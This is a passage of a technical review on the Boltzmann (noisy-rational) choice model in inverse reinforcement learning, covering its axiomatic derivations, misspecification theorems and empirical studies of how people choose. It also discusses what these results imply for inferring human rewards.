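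An observer who has watched a person choose between two options many times, and only wants to know which is better, can ignore the exact shape of the curve. The shape matters more when gaps are large and mistakes are rare. In the last row of the table, the person picks C over A about once in 80 comparisons under the logistic curve, and about once in 190 under normal noise. One such mistake is therefore much stronger evidence against a large gap if the noise is normal.

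The choice of curve can even reverse a ranking when the observer has to compare two options through others. Suppose a person picks A over C 99 per cent of the time, B over D 90 per cent and D over C 90 per cent, and nobody has asked them to compare A with B. An observer using the logistic curve infers odds of 99 to 1 for A over C and 81 to 1 (9 × 9) for B over C, and concludes that A is better. But if the person's noise is in fact normal, A lies 2.33 standard deviations above C and B lies 2.56 above it, so B is better and the person would choose it over A about 59 per cent of the time. Both curves meet Shah's requirements, yet using one in place of the other ranks A and B wrongly. Such indirect comparisons are common when annotators compare responses for training a language model, because they see only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

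### What singles out the exponential

Luce's condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adds to Shah's requirements that the odds between two options must stay the same whatever else is available. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' equivalent description, choosing A from three options has the same probability as first narrowing the three to A and B and then choosing A from that pair. For the Boltzmann commuter, the probability of choosing either A or B from the full set is 0.884, and the probability of choosing A when only A and B are available is 0.697. Their product is 0.616, the probability of choosing A from the full set.

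Two of the other rules break the condition. The commuter who takes the best route nine mornings in ten and otherwise chooses at random is equally likely to take B or C while A is open. When A closes, B becomes the best route, and the odds of B over C rise from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1. Normally distributed noise also breaks the condition, but only slightly. If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 2.33 to 1. Adding a third option as good as B, with independent noise, raises the odds of A over B to 2.51 to 1.

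Luce's condition doesn't imply that an option's strength is the exponential of its reward. Suppose three routes, A, B and C, have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a commuter chooses in proportion to reward, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Every route is possible, better routes are likelier, and the odds of A over B are 3 to 2 whether or not C is open. But if each reward rises by 100, the probabilities become almost equal, whereas under the Boltzmann model they wouldn't change.

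An observer who sees only choices can always define each option's reward as the logarithm of its strength. Luce's condition then gives the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but the exponential form is true by definition. It is a claim about people only when the reward also has another meaning, for example when a machine averages rewards over uncertain outcomes to decide which risks to take.

Random noise offers another route to the exponential. In the multinomial logit, an option's value is its reward plus a disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Write w(c) for exp(βr(c)). The probability that the value of option c stays below some level x is

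exp(−w(c) exp(−βx)).

The probability that several options all stay below x is the product of these terms, and multiplying them adds up the options' weights w. The best of a group therefore behaves like a single option whose weight is the group's total. The difference between two Gumbel disturbances follows the logistic curve, so option c beats all its rivals with probability w(c) divided by the sum of all the weights, which is the Boltzmann model.

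Pitis cites a stronger result from Yellott (1977). If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and there are at least three options, Luce's condition holds only when the noise is Gumbel. Additive noise of this kind and Luce's condition therefore together imply the exponential. Gumbel noise has some justification, because the largest of many random errors often roughly follows that distribution, and Pitis suggests that repeatedly picking the highest of several noisy estimates could produce it. He adds that making this exact for a sequence of decisions would require a separate defence of the noise model.

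Choice theory, random noise and the cost of information all lead to the exponential, which Pitis sees as evidence of its importance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, by his own account, several of the derivations have Luce's condition in common. A person whose choices violate that condition would undermine all of those derivations at once.

### Pitis's argument from differences in reward

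Pitis strengthens Luce's condition. He requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference between their rewards, through one function ψ that is the same for every pair:

P(a)/P(b) = ψ(r(a) − r(b)).

This excludes the commuter who chooses in proportion to reward, because adding 100 to every reward changed that commuter's odds but not the differences between rewards. Pitis also requires better options to be likelier, which is one of Shah's two requirements. This requirement makes ψ an increasing function.

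Now take three options a, b and c. Their odds have to fit together, since

P(a)/P(b) × P(b)/P(c) = P(a)/P(c).

If a is better than b by d₁ and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂. Substituting ψ gives

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

Adding gaps in reward therefore multiplies the odds. Mathematicians know this as Cauchy's multiplicative equation. To see what it forces, suppose a gap of 1 gives odds of 2.30, as for the commuter. A gap of 2 must then give 2.30 × 2.30, or 5.30. A gap of one half must give the square root, 1.52, because two such gaps make a whole one. The same reasoning settles every fraction, and since ψ always increases, it can't jump about between the fractions. The only solution is

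ψ(d) = exp(βd),

where β is the logarithm of the odds for a gap of 1, and is positive because better options are likelier. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the result is the Boltzmann model. All the options are now possible as well, although Pitis didn't need to assume that separately, because an exponential is never zero.

The argument needs three options because the equation comes from comparing three sets of odds. Two options give only one set of odds, with nothing to multiply, so any increasing curve that treats the options alike meets the conditions, including the curve from normal noise. Pitis points out that his theorem therefore doesn't require the logistic curve for the two-way comparisons used to train language models. If the same people also chose from larger sets, and the odds between any two options stayed the same there as in pairs, the 70 per cent example would have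 to come out at 84.5 per cent.

Pitis's full theorem also covers the value of having a choice. He requires the probability of an option to depend only on how much value the person would lose if the option disappeared. Together with his other conditions, this makes the value of the three routes

(1/β) log Σ exp(βr(c)),

which is the soft maximum from maximum causal entropy, with β now written out. It equals the average reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. So entropy, which the earlier derivations put in at the start, here comes out at the end.

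This condition on value is new and, as Pitis says, strong. When C opens alongside A and B, the Boltzmann commuter's soft value rises from 2.43 to 2.58, but their average reward falls from 1.70 to 1.5 because they sometimes take C by mistake. Pitis treats the difference between soft value and average reward as the value of being able to choose, and concedes that his axioms don't explain why choice is valuable in itself. The exponential form doesn't need this condition, because it follows from the odds alone.

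Pitis presents his axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of describing how people choose. Luce's condition is useful in an agent because a designer can add or remove actions without readjusting the odds between the others. That usefulness is no reason to expect people's choices to meet the condition. For people it is a hypothesis, and Pitis describes a simple test of whether the odds between two options change when other options are added or removed.

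### Which departures leave the inferred reward usable

The minimal view implies that an observer can assume the wrong curve and still learn something useful. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this is true. In their setup, an observer with unlimited data assumes one choice rule while the person follows another. The observer finds a reward that reproduces the person's behaviour under the assumed rule. The easier of their two tests is whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The harder test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

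Suppose the observer assumes the Boltzmann model at each decision, scoring an action by what it would earn if the person acted perfectly afterwards. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward passes the easier test if, and only if, the person's behaviour always has these two features:

- The person takes every available action with some probability in every situation.
- In every situation, the actions the person is most likely to take are exactly the best ones.

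This is close to Shah's pair of requirements, except that only the top of the ranking has to be right. A commuter who takes A half the time, C 30 per cent and B 20 per cent fails Shah's test, because he takes C more often than B even though C is worse, yet an observer will correctly infer that A is best. The commuter who takes the best route nine mornings in ten and otherwise chooses at random also meets this condition. With β at 0.834, the observer infers that A is about 4 units better than B and C, and that B and C are equally good. The observer can therefore choose the best route while A is open, but can't tell which of B and C is better if roadworks close A.

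Skalse and Abate require more than Shah does in one respect, because a person must take two actions equally often if both are best. If someone has two equally good best routes but habitually takes one, the observer will wrongly infer that the other is worse. Skalse and Abate think that most sensible algorithms would work without the condition that every action has a nonzero probability, because they would treat an action the person never takes as merely rare.

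This theorem holds for any assumed rule, exponential or not, that has the two features and is flexible enough to reproduce every pattern of positive probabilities. For choices between two actions, an observer who assumed normal noise would be equally safe. This is the best support for the minimal view, since it shows that the rules' shared properties, rather than the particular curve, protect the inference.

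The observer passes the harder test, recovering the full ranking of policies, only if the person really does follow the Boltzmann model, perhaps with a different β from the one assumed. Policies can include chance, so ranking them all requires the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose a commuter with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 takes routes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.628, 0.243 and 0.128, as one of the rival measures of spread predicted. Better routes are likelier and every route is possible, but a Boltzmann observer with β at 0.834 infers rewards of about 1.91, 0.77 and 0. Under the true rewards, always taking B is better than taking A 45 per cent of the time and C the rest, at 1 against 0.9, but under the inferred rewards the mixture is better, at 0.86 against 0.77.

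| How the person actually chooses | Right optimal policies? | Right ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Every action possible, better actions likelier, another curve | Yes | No |
| Best action most often, the rest in any order | Yes | No |
| Some worse action most often | No | No |

The maximum causal entropy model doesn't reliably fall into any of the first three rows. Suppose one road leads directly to a destination worth 1, while another soon forks into two paths worth 0.8 each. With β at 1, the soft value of the forking road is 0.8 + log 2, or 1.49, so the model predicts that 62 per cent of drivers will take it even though the direct road is best. An observer who scores each turn by the best path beyond it would conclude that drivers prefer the fork. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy gets the full ranking right only if people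 also follow that model, whatever weight they put on entropy. An observer who assumes that people always choose perfectly has no protection if that assumption is wrong.

These theorems allow rewards of any form, including restricted ones, but give no guarantee for behaviour that the model can't match. Most practical methods restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, and a Boltzmann model with such a reward can't match every pattern of choices. For example, a model with only a motorway weight and a bridge weight can't reproduce the choices of a commuter who crosses the bridge whenever they avoid the motorway.

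### Small errors and large ones

A pass-or-fail test of an inferred reward is crude because it treats a ranking with one near-tie reversed the same as a ranking that is upside down. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the tests with a distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward stays within a chosen distance of the person's true reward if and only if the person acts as a Boltzmann chooser would with some reward within that distance of the true one. A wrong β still causes no error. Skalse and Abate call this condition opaque, since it is hard to tell whether a real person meets it, and they turn to particular kinds of mistake.

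Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be nearly right even when people nearly follow the Boltzmann model. The same is true of any other rule in which choice probabilities change smoothly with reward. Suppose a commuter barely cares which of three routes they use, with rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. With β at 0.834, the probabilities are 0.336, 0.333 and 0.331. Reversing the rewards reverses the probabilities, so a shift of half a percentage point between the first and last routes is enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

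The result is less worrying for a commuter with clear preferences. If the usual probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 shift by a whole percentage point from A to B, the inferred gaps become about 0.93 and 1.05 instead of 1 and 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment, acknowledges that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to complete indifference, which few people are likely to have. Requiring large reward numbers would not help, because the theorem in the earlier 2024 paper also covers rewards of a fixed overall size, and rewards of 100.02, 100.01 and 100 are large but describe the same near-indifference.

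Mistakes about time and chance are harder to dismiss. In many tasks the observer has to assume a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a person gets a reward of 900 for arriving at a station and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty counts as 900, so the two cancel and have no effect on behaviour. With a factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, and each visit brings a net penalty of 10, far more than the gap between the best and worst routes. The observer can't tell from behaviour at one discount factor whether the person's reward contains such a pair, and so, by assuming a slightly different factor, can miss a strong preference or infer one the person doesn't have.

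Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the probabilities of an action's outcomes can lead to an inferred reward more or less unrelated to the true one. This holds for perfect choice, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy, so a better curve would not remove the problem. The results describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange rewards in advance might avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward is not one of them.

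Even when the observer has the right choice rule, an inferred reward that perfectly matches the person's behaviour in one setting may have the wrong optimal policies in a new setting where actions have different effects. Skalse and Abate show that this error can be as large as the distance measure allows. Shah's two requirements protect inferences about the choices the observer has watched, but not necessarily about other choices.

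### When a worse option is the likelier one

In his conversation with Filan, Shah acknowledged a more basic weakness in the Boltzmann model. People sometimes make systematic errors, repeating the same mistake in the same situation. The model can reconcile these errors with the person's true reward only by treating each one as separate bad luck, like a coin that comes up tails on every toss. Filan pointed out that an observer would instead infer that the person likes the bad option, and Shah agreed.

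Suppose the commuter's navigation app is out of date and shows A as slower than B, so the commuter takes B on nine mornings out of ten even though A better serves their aims. The Boltzmann observer, who earlier favoured the true hypothesis by about 790 to 1, now favours the rival that swaps A and B by the same odds. More mornings make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Normal noise would lead to the same conclusion, because the error comes from assuming that the better route is more likely to be chosen, and that assumption is built into every curve that meets Shah's requirements.

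Shah also expected an observer using the Boltzmann model to need more data than one who knows the person's biases, even when both would eventually infer the right reward. An observer who knew about the app could learn from the commuter's first few trips how much they value a quick journey, while one who didn't would attribute the same choices to taste or noise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such errors as the main reason to look beyond noisy choice altogether. They propose models of people who make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so that an observer can infer a goal even from a failed plan. A decision made after long thought would count as stronger evidence of what the person wants than one made in a hurry. In such a model, the more likely option is the one that seems better after limited thought. If the model also includes the commuter's reliance on the app, taking B one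 morning shows only that B looked faster on the app.

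## Evidence from studies of how people choose

Researchers have compared the Boltzmann model with how people behave in driving, puzzles, games and simple navigation. These comparisons are necessary because neither the entropy derivations nor the minimal view can show that people's choices follow an exponential curve. The studies reveal more about what people choose between and how consistently they choose than about the curve itself, because the rival models usually contain an exponential too.

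### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The best-known early comparison comes from the 2008 paper that introduced the maximum-entropy method. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They divided the record into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted their models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

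Each model predicted the route of a trip from its start and destination. The maximum-entropy model described each path by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and used one set of weights for all the drivers. It had three rivals. The first predicted the fastest route. The second, the maximum-margin method, scored routes so that the drivers' routes beat the alternatives by a clear margin. The third was the junction-by-junction Boltzmann model.

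| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log-probability of the route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann at each junction, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann at each junction, cheapest route by its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Boltzmann over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

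The whole-path model did best on every measure. Its advantage in log-probability means it typically gave the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability that the junction model did. Part of that advantage may come from a smaller set of options, because Ziebart and colleagues sped up the whole-path model by limiting it to a class of reasonably good paths.

The study supports treating a taxi driver's option as a whole path, but it doesn't test the exponential against another curve. The first two measures depend only on which route a model ranks first. In the whole-path model, this is the route with the highest reward, which would also rank first under any other curve that makes better options more likely. The third measure does test probabilities, but only two of the models produce them, and both are exponential.

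### Puzzles with a time limit

Ortega and Braun's theory, in which deciding takes effort, predicts that people with less time will choose less accurately and rely more on habit. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested this on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles. Participants had to colour three circles in the centre so that every patch matched at least one of them in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was right.

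The participants practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds each. They then did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long each would last. The test trials also included a fifth puzzle that nobody had practised.

Ortega and Stocker fitted Ortega and Braun's formula, using how often each person gave each answer across all the test trials as the prior. They also fitted the plain Boltzmann model, which has no prior. When people have almost no time to think, the plain model predicts that all eight answers become equally likely, while the model with a prior predicts that people give their habitual answers.

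When time was short, the participants' choices moved out of habit towards the answers they gave most often overall, which included all black, all white and the solution to the most common puzzle. The average error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and fitted probabilities, was 0.0347 bits for the model with a prior and 0.0498 bits for the plain model. The fitted β rose by roughly the same amount each time the time limit doubled.

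Ortega and Stocker had to estimate the rewards from the same choices they were trying to explain. With a single time limit, this would have guaranteed a good fit, since some set of rewards can reproduce any pattern of positive probabilities. With three limits, a good fit was not guaranteed, because each answer's reward had to stay the same while only β changed. But the model with a prior had the advantage of an extra set of probabilities taken from the data, and Ortega and Stocker measured both models' errors on the choices used for fitting.

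Even a perfect fit would support the formula only for this task, and it wouldn't show why the formula works. Ortega and Braun's cost of deciding produces these probabilities, but so do a random search that accepts answers with exponential probabilities and Gumbel noise with a suitable bonus for familiar answers. An observer who sees only the choice frequencies can't tell these explanations apart.

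A different problem arose with the unpractised puzzle, which was the most common puzzle with its colours reversed. The participants didn't notice the connection and mostly failed to learn the solution, so the model gave the puzzle's eight answers nearly equal rewards. The participants presumably wanted to solve this puzzle as much as the others, which means the fitted reward here measured their skill.

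Time pressure may also change more than β. *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* (2023) reports that people under time pressure switched to simpler decision rules that used fewer features. Under the most intense pressure, the rule that best described their choices used only two features. Lowering β would model these people as responding more noisily to every feature, although they had stopped using some of them.

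### When a new option changes the odds

The Boltzmann model implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and researchers have named three main ways in which people violate it. Suppose a commuter chooses between toll road A, which takes 20 minutes and costs $6, and free road B, which takes 40 minutes, and then a third road opens.

| Effect | The new road | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
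| Similarity | 21 minutes, $5.50 | The new road takes most of its traffic from A, which it resembles, so the odds of A over B fall |
| Attraction | 25 minutes, $7 | The new road is slower and dearer than A, which makes A look good, so the odds of A over B rise |
| Compromise | 10 minutes, $14 | A is now the middle option on both time and price, so the odds of A over B rise |

The attraction effect is the hardest to reconcile with a noisy choice model, because adding a competitor to A can raise A's own probability. Under the Boltzmann model, a new option always takes some probability from every other option. Replacing the exponential with normal noise doesn't help, because an extra rival can never make A win more often if people add random noise to fixed rewards and pick the highest total. A model can produce the attraction effect only if it lets the value of A depend on what else is available.

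Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, measured the similarity effect with paths across a grid on a computer screen. They recruited 80 people online. Each person in one group chose between two equally short paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The other group had two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. Both groups also saw a path straight through the obstacle, which served as an attention check, and the researchers excluded three people who failed it.

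In the first group, 47.5 per cent went left. Bobu and colleagues used this figure to calculate each model's prediction for the second group, so they didn't need to know how much people liked each side.

| Second group | Left path | The three right paths together |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Similarity-corrected prediction | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| What people chose | 0.41 | 0.59 |

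The odds of choosing the left path over a single right path rose from 0.9 in the first group to about 2 in the second, using the average for the three right paths. Under the Boltzmann model, they should have stayed at 0.9.

Bobu and colleagues' corrected model, called LESS, keeps the exponential but divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

P(c) ∝ exp(βr(c)) / Σ s(c, c′).

Here s(c, c′) measures how similar two options are, and the sum runs over all the options. If no two options are alike, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model. If three are identical, each gets a third of the weight it would have alone. This correction deals with the earlier problem of the car park with four exits, as long as the modeller measures similarity by features that matter to the person.

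The evidence against the Boltzmann prediction is weaker than it first appears. If the prediction of 0.23 were exactly right, a result this far from it would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But the prediction is based on the first group's 47.5 per cent, which comes from 40 people. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises that probability to about 8 per cent. The 37 people in the second group also favoured one of the right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues describe their options as simplistic and call for studies in more realistic settings.

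Bobu and colleagues also tried LESS on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Such an arm has too many possible paths to list, so the researchers used random samples of between 10 and 1,000 paths as the option set. They checked how much the inferred preferences changed from one sample to another.

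In the laptop task, with a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model for samples of up to 100 paths. With 300 or more, there was no significant difference. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They couldn't check which model was more accurate, because they didn't know the participants' true rewards.

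### Repeating the same mistake

Accidents could explain the bad choices in each of the studies so far, but systematic errors are harder to explain that way. Shah gave an example in his conversation with Filan. A person choosing between one chocolate in 30 days and two in 31 days may prefer to wait the extra day for two. But when the thirtieth day comes, they take one chocolate immediately. They would probably do the same next month, because they have a lasting tendency to overvalue what they can have now.

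Suppose the commuter with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 takes the worst route, C, ten mornings in a row. At β = 0.834 each of these choices has a probability of 0.116. The Boltzmann model treats them as independent, so the probability of all ten is

0.116¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000004,

or about 4 in 10 billion. Lowering β helps, but not enough. Even when β is zero and the commuter chooses completely at random, ten mornings on C have a probability of only 1 in 59,049.

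An observer who considers other rewards can explain the record much more easily by supposing that C is the best route and A the worst. Each trip on C then has a probability of 0.616, and the record favours this hypothesis by about 18 million to 1. The observer concludes, as Filan and Shah feared, that the person wanted the mistake. But if the ten mornings reflect a single choice that became a habit, the whole record has a probability of 0.116, which is unremarkable.

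Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, build this kind of consistency into the model. They assume that a person chooses a whole policy, which says what to do in every situation, and that better policies are likelier:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)).

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. The paper's example is a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken A for four days. An observer who already knows the rewards and uses the ordinary Boltzmann model will predict B on the fifth day, because earlier choices don't affect that model's predictions. Under the policy model, four days on A are evidence that this person's policy is to take A, so the observer predicts A again.

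Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The games lasted about three minutes and used three kitchen layouts. At each moment, a model had to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. The policy model received the game's reward but no human data in advance. One alternative, a behaviour-cloning model, had learned to imitate people from recordings of other games in the same kitchens.

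The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning. It could learn, for example, that a player repeatedly made the same wrong move in the same spot, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting the right one. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside a simulated human, and those trained with the policy model scored consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model.

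The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, most of the recorded actions were "stay", which means doing nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, though they remained worse than those of the policy model and behaviour cloning. Second, they set β to 10, roughly the lowest value at which the simulated cooks still earned a reasonable score, instead of fitting it to the players. Random guessing is the Boltzmann model with β at zero, so a β fitted to these players could not have described them worse than random guessing does.

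The policy model still uses the exponential but changes what people are assumed to choose, so its success is not evidence for a different curve. In Pittsburgh, too, prediction improved when the model applied the formula to a whole path instead of a turn.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better reward inference, because Laidlaw and Dragan's formula uses a policy's total reward. Suppose the commuter's ten mornings count equally and β stays at 0.834. Always taking A then earns 20 more than always taking C, so the formula again makes A about 18 million times as likely as C. The observer predicts the eleventh morning correctly but still concludes that the commuter must like C. If β instead applies to the average reward per morning, A is only 5.3 times as likely, and the evidence for that mistaken conclusion is much weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference,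 but they leave the test to later work.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Recent studies have questioned other assumptions that usually accompany the formula, such as the assumption that people plan all the way to the end of a task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard method that makes this assumption with one in which people look only a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others. The limited-foresight method trains four planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate component sets each planner's weight in each situation.

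The researchers tested both methods on two simulated tasks that people had played in real time. In one, 52 people crossed a road with traffic, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The researchers scored each model by how often its most probable action matched the person's, in road layouts or traffic scenarios kept out of training.

| Task | Participants | Planning to the end | Limited, varying foresight |
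|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 52 | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 47 | 62.9% | 71.8% |

These gains are large for a change that keeps the maximum-entropy framework. The two scores alone don't prove that limited foresight caused them, since the new method is also more flexible and fits its planners' weights directly to people's actions. But Kim and colleagues cite similar evidence from Barnes and colleagues, who found in 2024 that a model with a ten-step planning horizon predicted drivers' routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon.

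It is also doubtful that one β can describe a person across different problems. Economists call the Boltzmann model quantal response when they apply it to games. In this model, players usually but not always choose the action with the best expected payoff. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) uses 93,460 human decisions to compare models that have the same noise in every game with models in which a neural network sets the noise for each game. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that people get worse at finding the best response as games become more complex. A β estimated from easy games would therefore be too high for hard ones, and an observer who used it there would mistake some of the person's errors for preferences.

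*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares the curve with a different rule by reanalysing experiments in which people judged which of two sources a sample had come from. In an older model, people switch from one answer to the other at fixed cutoffs. That model fitted badly, especially in the easy cases. A logistic model with the same number of parameters fitted much better, scoring 3,554 against 3,912 on a measure where lower is better.

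This is evidence that people's judgements change gradually with the evidence, at least in this task, but it is weaker evidence for the logistic curve in particular. The older model allowed only whole-number cutoffs, which made it less flexible, and a small neural network made almost the same predictions as the logistic model. With only two possible answers, normally distributed noise would also be hard to rule out.

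Evidence from the comparisons used to train language models is less favourable. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports experiments in which annotators rated how much better one response was than another. The Bradley–Terry model predicted these ratings poorly. Part of the problem is that how often people prefer something can differ from how much they prefer it. For example, nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. If the two percentages are equal, the model assigns both improvements the same gain in reward. Most training datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show what the percentages are.

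Other researchers start from a different choice rule. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), which models how people choose airlines, assumes that a customer takes the best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random. It uses the Boltzmann formula only to check whether the results depend on that assumption.

*A Random Rule Model* (2026) goes further and removes the noise from individual decisions. It assumes that people switch at random between a few simple rules, each of which always gives the same answer in the same situation. For example, a commuter might take the fastest road on some mornings and the cheapest on others. Someone who saw only how often the commuter took each road might call the choices noisy, although every trip followed a rule exactly. The model still uses an exponential, but to set how often a person follows each rule.

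## Evidence from inferring rewards with the wrong choice model

People don't choose exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, but an observer who uses it might still infer a reward that is good enough to act on. To measure the error in an inferred reward, researchers need to know the true one, and they can't directly observe what a real person wants. In most experiments, they therefore simulate people and program their rewards and ways of choosing. Experiments with human participants are rarer and smaller, and researchers usually tell the participants what to aim for.

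### Any reward can explain any behaviour

An observer who distrusts the Boltzmann model still has to assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both a person's reward and how that person chooses. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases.

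Suppose a commuter takes route A every morning. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | A is the best route |
| Always takes the worst route | A is the worst route |
| Takes A whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |

The last planner is compatible with every possible reward, so the record can't rule any out. Watching the commuter in other cities doesn't help either, because someone who wanted the opposite and always failed to get it would act the same way there.

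Scientists often settle such questions by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first row turns it into a program for the second, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish a reward from its opposite. The third row may well be simpler than any realistic account of a person, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A realistic account would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number can change what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

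The Boltzmann formula contains the same ambiguity. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β at 0.834 give the same probabilities as rewards of −2, −1 and 0 with β at −0.834. An observer who requires β to be positive rules out the second explanation by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

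Without any such assumption, a machine observing someone's choices can do little to limit its worst possible loss. Suppose there are two routes, each worth something between −1 and 1. A machine that picks A could lose 2 relative to picking B, if A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee to reduce the worst loss by more than half.

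This result means that critics of the Boltzmann model have to propose a different assumption to compare it with. It doesn't favour the Boltzmann model over the alternatives.

### Learning biases in simulated gridworlds

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make weaker assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, the paper on learning biases that Filan and Shah discussed. All of the demonstrators were simulated. They moved around 14-by-14 grids, and their moves sometimes slipped sideways. Seven squares on each grid carried a reward or a penalty.

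Six of the twelve demonstrators always took the action that seemed best to them. One planned perfectly. Two overvalued immediate rewards, though one of these anticipated this tendency and planned around it. The fourth looked only a few steps ahead, the fifth was too confident that its moves would succeed, and the sixth was not confident enough. The other six matched these but chose with Boltzmann noise.

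The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. In another, without known rewards, they first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann planner and kept it fixed while inferring rewards.

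The score is the true reward a machine earns by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures average the paper's results for individual demonstrators.

| What the observer did | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
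| Learned the planner, starting from perfect choice | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned the planner, starting from nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn did even worse, at −3.9. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, the network that started from nothing predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started from perfect choice. So a model can predict behaviour better than its rivals even when the reward it infers is almost worthless. This matters for the studies of human choice, which mostly compare models by how well they predict.

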